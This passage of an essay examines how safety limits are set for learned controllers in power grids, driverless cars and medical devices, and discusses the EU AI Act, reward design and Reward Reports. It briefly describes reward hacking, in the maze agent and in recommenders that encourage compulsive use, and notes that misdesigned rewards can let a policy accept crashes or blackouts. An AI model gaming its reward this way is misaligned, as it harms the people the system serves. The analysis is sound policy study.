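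The UK government's *Annex C* (2013) derives the figure from two prices. Keeping an extra megawatt of capacity costs about £47,180 a year, based on the cheapest new power station built for peaks in demand. Each hour of shortage in which that megawatt is available saves one megawatt-hour, which consumers value at £16,950. The extra capacity is worth buying as long as the expected hours of shortage, multiplied by £16,950, come to more than £47,180. The two are equal at

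47,180 / 16,950 = 2.78 hours a year

which the government rounded to three. Different assumptions give quite different answers, in hours a year:

| Value of a lost megawatt-hour | Low-cost power station | Central cost | High-cost power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35,490 (small and medium businesses) | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| £16,950 (weighted average) | 1.88 | 2.78 | 3.91 |
| £10,290 (households) | 3.10 | 4.59 | 6.43 |

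The government based the value of lost supply on a survey of households and smaller businesses, using the payment people would want for putting up with an outage. People would have paid less to avoid one, so using that lower figure would have produced a looser standard.

Few numerical limits in any sector are derived so explicitly. This formula sets the limit where cost equals benefit, whereas ALARP requires spending beyond that point. Weighting costs and benefits equally is reasonable when the people who suffer the shortages also pay for the power stations. It is harder to defend for someone who depends on a ventilator at home, whose loss is far greater than £16,950 per megawatt-hour.

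The formula also overstates the cost of most shortages, which makes the standard too strict by its own logic. Britain counts a shortage from the moment the grid operator starts emergency measures, such as a barely noticeable cut in voltage, and most shortages would end there. But the formula values all of them at £16,950, which is the cost of being cut off, as an expert panel notes in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026).

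Since 2014, the government has bought more security than the three-hour standard requires. The panel observes that the grid operator, NESO, would share the blame for a blackout but pays nothing for excess capacity, so it has reason to be cautious. The panel found no sign that NESO had substantially exploited its position. Both prices in the formula are now more than ten years old, and the panel wants the government to review the standard.

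A limit on expected hours has the same weakness as any limit on an average. Three hours of a 10 MW shortage count the same as three hours of a 10,000 MW shortage. *Expected energy unserved*, which *Resource Adequacy and Capacity Procurement* (2023) defines as the expected volume of demand not supplied, reflects the size of a shortage but treats one long outage like many short ones that add up to the same energy. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) adds extra costs for long outages because the usual value of lost supply leaves out some of their harms. LCP Delta and Frontier Economics' *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition*, a study for the government, warns that the three-hour standard may not reflect the new risks of a fully decarbonised grid. A limit on conditional value at risk would cover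 the worst years better.

The three hours cover shortages of generation, not mistakes in running the network, so the designer of a learned grid controller shouldn't treat them as an allowance for the controller's errors. The controller needs its own, much smaller allowance, and it also has to satisfy N-1.

### Learning to run a power network

RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, started a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network" to find out whether reinforcement learning could help. Participants controlled a simulated grid, mainly by changing its *topology*, or how substations connect the lines. Rerouting power this way can relieve an overloaded line without paying a generator to change its output.

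The first competition ran for six weeks in 2019. Policies had to control a small network with 20 lines and 5 generators for several simulated days in five-minute steps. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the winning team combined reinforcement learning with imitation. In 2020 the network grew to 59 lines and 22 generators, and experienced reinforcement-learning researchers won the first of that year's two contests. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) still described the field as at its very beginning, with methods partly tailored to the competitions.

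A policy could score highly in these contests without being safe enough for a real operator, who would never accept a blackout in return for better performance elsewhere. In 2019, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), a participant scored zero in any scenario where its network collapsed. The organisers added up the scores from ten secret test scenarios, so a policy that blacked out the grid in one of them lost about a tenth of its possible points and could still have beaten a cautious rival.

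Learned policies have not clearly outperformed conventional methods since. The winning entry in a 2023 contest combined topology changes, continuous control and operators' rules of thumb, according to *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026). That paper's controller ranks actions by their predicted congestion and cost. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) trains a neural network to predict which actions risk an overload, so the policy considers only a short list. This method balanced speed and quality well on three simulated grids, but specialised methods did better on a larger network with 118 connection points. If a conventional search works as well as a learned policy, the nuclear regulators' advice to prefer simple technology applies to grids too.

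Researchers also measure violations in ways that are hard to compare. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026), which uses data based on a real German network, reports how much the policy reduces the size of violations, how many cases still have a violation, and how many violations a detector misses. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, counts the points on a local network where the voltage is outside a safe band, then averages the count over time. An average of 0.1 could mean that a single point is slightly outside the band a tenth of the time, or that all 30 points on a network are outside it at once for one half-hour in every 300, which is about every six days. The second pattern is far worse, and a regulator would need to see the two reported separately.

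No published evidence shows a transmission operator letting a learned policy switch lines without a person's approval. Most of the research is on tools that advise human operators. RTE and the American research institute EPRI presented the 2021 competition as a step towards a "control center digital assistant", according to the references in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) says that operators must be able to audit a policy's recommendations. Advice suits this task because an overloaded line usually takes minutes to overheat, so operators have time to simulate the proposed switch, check it against N-1 and reject it if necessary. Human approval would be too slow for a controller that has to correct the grid's frequency within a second.

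### Does efficiency use up the safety margin?

An efficient controller saves money partly by using spare capacity that is also needed to handle unexpected events. *PowerZooJax* reports this conflict in its own task, where reducing the energy lost in the wires often pushes voltages closer to the edge of the safe band. A policy that keeps voltages just inside the band records no violations, so it looks as safe as one that keeps them in the middle.

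The difference appears only when something disturbs many sites at once. Suppose learned controllers raise each of 50 plants from 80% to 95% of its limit, and a heatwave then adds 10 percentage points everywhere. All 50 plants exceed their limits on the same afternoon, whereas none would have at 80%. Each controller could have met its own constraint until then, and testing them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

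In April 2025, voltages in Spain rose too high and generators disconnected to avoid damage. This pushed the voltage higher still, and within seconds mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Conventional equipment was enough to cause this blackout, and thousands of learned controllers holding voltages near the upper limit would make the initial rise more likely.

The objection holds for a controller rewarded only for efficiency, but designers can also reward spare capacity. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) explains that the score in the 2019 grid competition gave incentives to maximise the margin on every line. DeepMind's narrower operating range in the data centres served a similar purpose. Where a failure could spread, a fixed margin is better still, because the controller cannot trade it for savings elsewhere. For example, a rule could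 limit lines to 90% of their rating in normal use.

Safety margins at each site do not protect the grid when many controllers act in the same way at once. A single home-heating controller can at worst leave a family cold for an evening. But if a million homes used the same learned policy, and a price signal led it to switch on 2 kW of heating in each home at once, demand would jump by 2,000 MW. That would be a larger shock than the failure of the biggest power station, and larger than the 1,800 MW sudden loss of generation that Britain plans its grid to withstand.

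The N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the failure of any one component, offers a way to set the limit. Engineers treat components as separate when they fail separately, but a million copies of one policy may all fail together. For this purpose they count as a single component, and the grid should be able to survive all of them acting wrongly at the same moment. The company that runs them could meet that requirement by staggering their responses, capping how much total demand may change in a minute, and sending updates to a few thousand homes before the rest. An office owner can still decide how warm the rooms may get, but the grid operator should have a say once the same software controls enough buildings to affect the grid.

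## Who should set the level, and is the sector the right basis for it?

The British ministers who adopted the three-hour standard for electricity knew they were deciding how much harm to allow. With a learned controller, many people each make part of that decision, and the engineers who make the last part may think they are only tuning software.

### From the statute to the code

For a driverless car in the European Union, at least five groups of people help to decide how safe it must be.

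| Who decides | What they decide | Driverless car in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Which risks need rules, and who writes them | Parliament and national governments left the technical rules to the European Commission |
| Sector regulator | How safe is safe enough | No riskier than human-driven vehicles, with an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour |
| Standards committee | How rigorously engineers must develop each part | ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to D |
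| Manufacturer | How to divide the permitted risk between hazards | So much for the driving policy, so much for brakes and tyres |
| Engineer | What the software optimises | How many points a collision costs in the reward |

The collision penalty in a driving policy's reward directly affects what the policy learns, but nobody above the developer sets it. ISO 26262 does not specify how to weigh kilometres of progress against crashes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the safety, comfort, progress and traffic-rule terms in published driving rewards are often poorly formulated and follow no common standard.

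Suppose an engineer gives a driving policy 1 point per kilometre and takes away 100 points for each collision, while a parked car scores zero. Driving then scores higher than staying parked if the policy crashes less than once every 100 kilometres, so a policy that crashes every 150 kilometres beats parking. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have an injury crash about every 430,000 kilometres. The engineer would have to raise the penalty to about 430,000 points for parking to score higher than any policy that crashes more often than that.

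*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this test to nine published reward functions. Under even the most cautious of them, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. These rewards came from research, and a car with a good safety layer doesn't depend on its reward alone. Probably none of the researchers meant to endorse such driving. They needed a crash penalty that made training work, but that penalty also determined how often a policy could crash and still be acceptable.

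A cost limit can hide the same kind of judgement. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, lets researchers adjust a task's difficulty by tightening or loosening the limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the usual Safety Gymnasium limit of 25 by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, to get a limit per step. When γ is 0.999, the result is 0.025, the same as spreading 25 evenly over 1,000 steps. An engineer who lowered γ to 0.99 to help the algorithm learn would raise the limit to 0.25, allowing ten times as much harm per step, perhaps without noticing.

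Companies could prevent this by treating the penalty, the cost limit and the discount factor on costs as safety decisions. The engineer would record how much harm each value allows in ordinary units, such as injuries per million hours, and a named person responsible for safety would approve the value.

### How the EU's AI Act grades risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems, imposes transparency duties on some others and leaves the rest alone. A learned controller can count as high-risk either because it is a regulated product (or a safety component of one) that needs assessment by an outside body, or because its use is on a list that includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply.

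In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed most of the high-risk rules:

| Kind of system | Example | Which rules apply | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | Safety component in a power grid | The Act's high-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Most regulated products | Insulin controller | The Act's requirements, checked during the product's normal assessment | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
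| Machinery | Station cleaning machine | Matching requirements, which the Commission must add to the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | Robotaxi, autopilot | The sector's own rules, whose authors must take the Act's requirements into account | Depends on the sector's rules |

Makers of cars and aircraft therefore have to watch the UN vehicle rules and EASA's proposals more closely than the Act itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an independent guide, explains that the amendment put a duty to take the Act into account in seven more articles of the aviation regulation. An official can take a requirement into account and still leave it out, so this duty is weaker than the one for machinery, where the Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the Act.

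The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until those that remain are acceptable, but it gives no number for what is acceptable. Standards could supply more detail, and a company that follows an official *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Until more appear, manufacturers and their assessors have to work out for themselves what the requirements mean.

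The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which matters for learned controllers because companies often buy them to save energy or time. A system no longer counts if companies use it solely for the non-safety side of tasks such as performance optimisation, convenience or quality control. But it does count if its failure would endanger health or safety, so the maker of the station cleaning machine couldn't avoid the rules by calling its policy a way to clean more floor per hour.

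The answer is less clear if the machine also has an independent safety layer that stops it before it hits anyone. A policy failure would be dangerous without the layer but usually harmless with it, and the amended definition doesn't specify which case to consider. Exempting the policy would encourage companies to build such layers, but the exemption should depend on evidence that the layer works when the policy fails.

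The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. That is a fair description of the new dates, but moving machinery to its own rules does change who decides.

If a company puts one unit of a model on the market before the delayed deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company with a frozen policy may therefore put off an improvement that would make the controller safer.

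### The case for sectors

The AI Act's separate routes follow the boundaries of older product laws, and there are good reasons to keep those boundaries. Officials who review insulin pumps know how insulin acts, and aviation regulators have learned from MCAS how pilots respond to a confusing alarm. A single AI regulator would have to hire or rebuild this expertise.

Agencies also collect accident data by sector. They count road deaths and air crashes, but nobody publishes an accident rate for "controllers of medium severity". A regulator needs the old system's accident record to apply GAMAB, the rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Courts likewise have long experience of deciding what a doctor, a driver or a factory owner owes to other people, so an injured person has some idea whom to sue.

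People also expect different levels of safety from different sectors, as the surveys of acceptable risk found, and a regulator who ignored those expectations would soon lose public support.

### What the sector leaves out

A controller's sector is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. In a hospital, one learned policy might run the laundry's dryers and another a patient's ventilator. Cars have software for seat warming and for emergency braking. A single limit strict enough for the ventilator would make the dryers far too expensive, and one loose enough for the dryers could kill patients. Sector regulators already allow for such differences. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, and aviation regulators sort failures into five. The objection is therefore to giving a whole sector one level, not to having sector regulators.

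Setting the level is harder when a company sells the same controller in several sectors. Suppose a policy steers delivery robots and bumps into someone once in 10,000 hours. In a warehouse full of healthy adults, perhaps one bump in 100,000 is fatal. In a hospital, where many people are frail, it might be one in 1,000. The risk of death is then 10⁻⁹ an hour in the warehouse and 10⁻⁷ in the hospital, so the hospital needs a limit on bumps 100 times as strict to keep the risk of death equal. A care home needs the same limit as the hospital, even if a different agency inspects it, because its residents are just as frail.

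Harm can also build up in a sector that people consider harmless. If a learned heating controller sometimes let bedrooms get too cold and so raised each resident's annual risk of death by 1 in 10 million, the added risk would be a tenth of what HSE treats as broadly acceptable. Among 100 million residents, it would still cause about ten deaths a year. No single household would notice, and an inspector who assessed one heating system at a time would pass them all.

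### Grading by function and consequence

Alternatively, the inspector could ignore the sector at first and ask what the controller does, what could happen if it went wrong, who would be hurt, whether anyone could step in, and how many copies will run at once. The answers would then determine the limit. The hospital robot and the care-home robot would get the same limit, while the ventilator and the dryers would get different ones.

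The drawback is that someone has to do a hazard analysis before anyone knows which rules apply. A small company can't estimate the cost of approval until it has paid for the analysis. It also has an interest in a lower hazard rating, and may reach one in good faith, as Boeing may have done with MCAS. A sector label is cruder, but it's quick to apply and hard to dispute.

Two existing schemes suggest how to reduce this drawback. Europe's SORA method for drones starts from a few facts that anyone can check, and the FDA puts new types of device in its strictest class by default. A regulator could combine them by grading each controller provisionally from a short list of checkable facts, and lowering the grade only after reviewing a full hazard analysis. The regulator would have to be able to use the list to clear harmless products, such as seat heaters, within an afternoon, or the scheme would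 delay thousands of them.

Regulators would still choose reviewers by sector, since an aviation engineer is a poor judge of insulin doses. They would set the strictness of the limit according to the consequences of failure. The EU's failure test for safety components partly follows this approach, but it only separates controllers that qualify from those that don't. A regulator would still need to grade the qualifying controllers by severity, because failures that endanger health can cause anything from a bruise to a mass poisoning.

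### Four design choices and their risks

Regulators can grade a controller by its consequences only if they know what it is optimising. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), Gilbert, Dean and colleagues argue that specifying a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy". They link four design choices to four kinds of risk.

| Design choice | Associated risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
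| How far ahead the policy plans | *Inappropriate flow* of information between people in different roles | To plan further ahead, a video service tracks what keeps both viewers and video-makers on its platform |
| What earns reward | *Reward hacking* | An agent rewarded for getting closer to a goal goes around a maze instead of through it |
| What information the policy uses | *Regulatory capture* | Cars at a junction measure only the distance to other vehicles and ignore pedestrians' glances and drivers' hand signals |
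| Whether several policies learn together | *Goodhart's law*, by which a measure stops working once others react to it | Trading programs reacted to one another in 2010 and briefly caused a trillion-dollar market loss |

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulator. Gilbert and colleagues extend the term to cases where one company's vehicles dominate a city and the authorities start redesigning streets to suit the vehicles' sensors. They compare this to how pedestrians lost the streets to cars a century ago, when people came to see jaywalking as the pedestrian's fault. A company with a citywide fleet also decides which burdens the public must bear, such as potholes on the roads where its software sends the most vehicles. A limit on crashes would not cover these burdens or the redesign of streets.

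Their main worry about social media is reward hacking. A policy that plans further ahead could learn to notice when a user is about to leave and offer something to keep her there. This is another sector where harm can build up even though no single decision looks dangerous, because a policy that makes billions of trivial recommendations could encourage compulsive use.

Energy is easier in one respect, because physics largely determines how electricity flows, but the people and companies on the grid are less predictable. In 2016 a storm and falling wind output left South Australia short of power. The system automatically drew more from Victoria, overloading the line between the two states, and South Australia lost its whole supply. Gilbert and colleagues trace the scale of the failure partly to companies that did not behave as the system's designers had assumed. They also point out that a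 learned controller could ration power as easily as share it more fairly. If the reward counts only total cost, the controller may cut power to the customers who are cheapest to disconnect.

The argument is limited as evidence because no learned policy caused the South Australian blackout, and the three cases mostly describe systems that companies had yet to build. But the cases do show that an accident rate leaves out some harms, and that somebody has to choose who benefits from a more efficient service.

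### A public record of what a system optimises

Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers publish a *Reward Report* for each system and keep it up to date. The report would cover the system's goal, its known ways of failing, the agencies and people it affects, its reward details, test results and maintenance plan. Designers would also record which alternatives they rejected and why. A change log would list every update and the events that should trigger a new review.

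For an insulin pump, such a report might state that the designers considered a reward that saved money on insulin but rejected it because simulated patients did worse. A doctor could then check that a later update had not reintroduced that reward. However, none of the proposed headings specifically covers the limit on harm and where it came from, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

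Reward reports have had little practical use since 2022. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) includes sample reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. Anyone can contribute more through a public repository. The AI company Hugging Face teaches the method in a section of its reinforcement learning course that Lambert wrote. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), cites the original proposal. There is no public sign that any regulator requires the reports or that any hospital, grid or vehicle fleet operator has adopted them.

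Liability may be part of the reason. Gilbert and colleagues want the reports to make harm more foreseeable, so that courts can tell when a designer was negligent. A company's lawyers will see this as a reason not to record a safer design that the company rejected. Volunteers can't supply the missing documentation either, because outsiders can't document a reward function they have never seen. Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation* nevertheless says that the burden of documentation falls on the public, because many of the most influential systems are inside private companies.

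A legal duty to publish would work better. The AI Act already requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to state what the system is designed to optimise for, but that documentation goes to authorities and assessors, not to the people exposed to the risk. Legislators could require companies to publish a short version with the goal, the limit on harm, the reasons for that limit and the date of the last change. Companies could do this without revealing their source code.

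### Who should have a say

People's claim to a say in the limit on a risk is strongest when they can't refuse the risk. An Omnipod 5 user can choose her own glucose target, but not below the minimum the FDA has cleared. A neighbour of a power station has no such choice, so her say has to come through politics or a public inquiry. Either process can produce a numerical limit, as the Hinkley Point inquiry did for new nuclear stations.

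The weak agreement in the risk surveys suggests that a public vote on the value of d would mean little. People can answer more concrete questions, such as whether it is acceptable for a robotaxi that is safer overall to be more dangerous for cyclists. People who would benefit from a controller should also be consulted. A meeting of people worried about automatic insulin pumps may not include anyone who fears dying of low glucose in her sleep while she waits for the pump to go on sale.

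Groups that represent particular people can raise questions that engineers often miss. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that organisations such as the American Association of People with Disabilities examine how learned systems affect the people they represent. Wheelchair users would probably have asked early on whether the station cleaning machine could tell a wheelchair from a luggage trolley. Such groups need money to pay experts and access to test results, or they will be unable to challenge the company's engineers effectively.

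Companies have to be involved as well, because they know their systems best. Some have proposed strict limits, such as the Mobileye researchers' target of 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour. A company risks little at first by promising to meet a target that no test fleet could check, but its fleet's record can later show that it is missing the target. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would take about 11 million hours. A fleet that met Mobileye's target would have only about a 1% chance of a fatal crash in that time, so a single one would be strong evidence that the fleet was missing the target.

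How far to trust a company's proposed limit depends largely on who bears the consequences if the limit is wrong. A robotaxi company gains from every extra mile, while pedestrians bear part of the risk, so it may prefer a loose limit. Britain's grid operator has an incentive to prefer a strict one because it doesn't pay for spare capacity. A market leader may also favour a strict limit because its rivals can't meet it.

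A company should be free to propose a limit and to tighten it, but not to approve or loosen it on its own. The regulator should see how the company derived the limit and have someone else repeat the calculation. It should also ask for the limits the company considered and rejected, since a limit changed after the test results came in needs a better explanation than one fixed beforehand.
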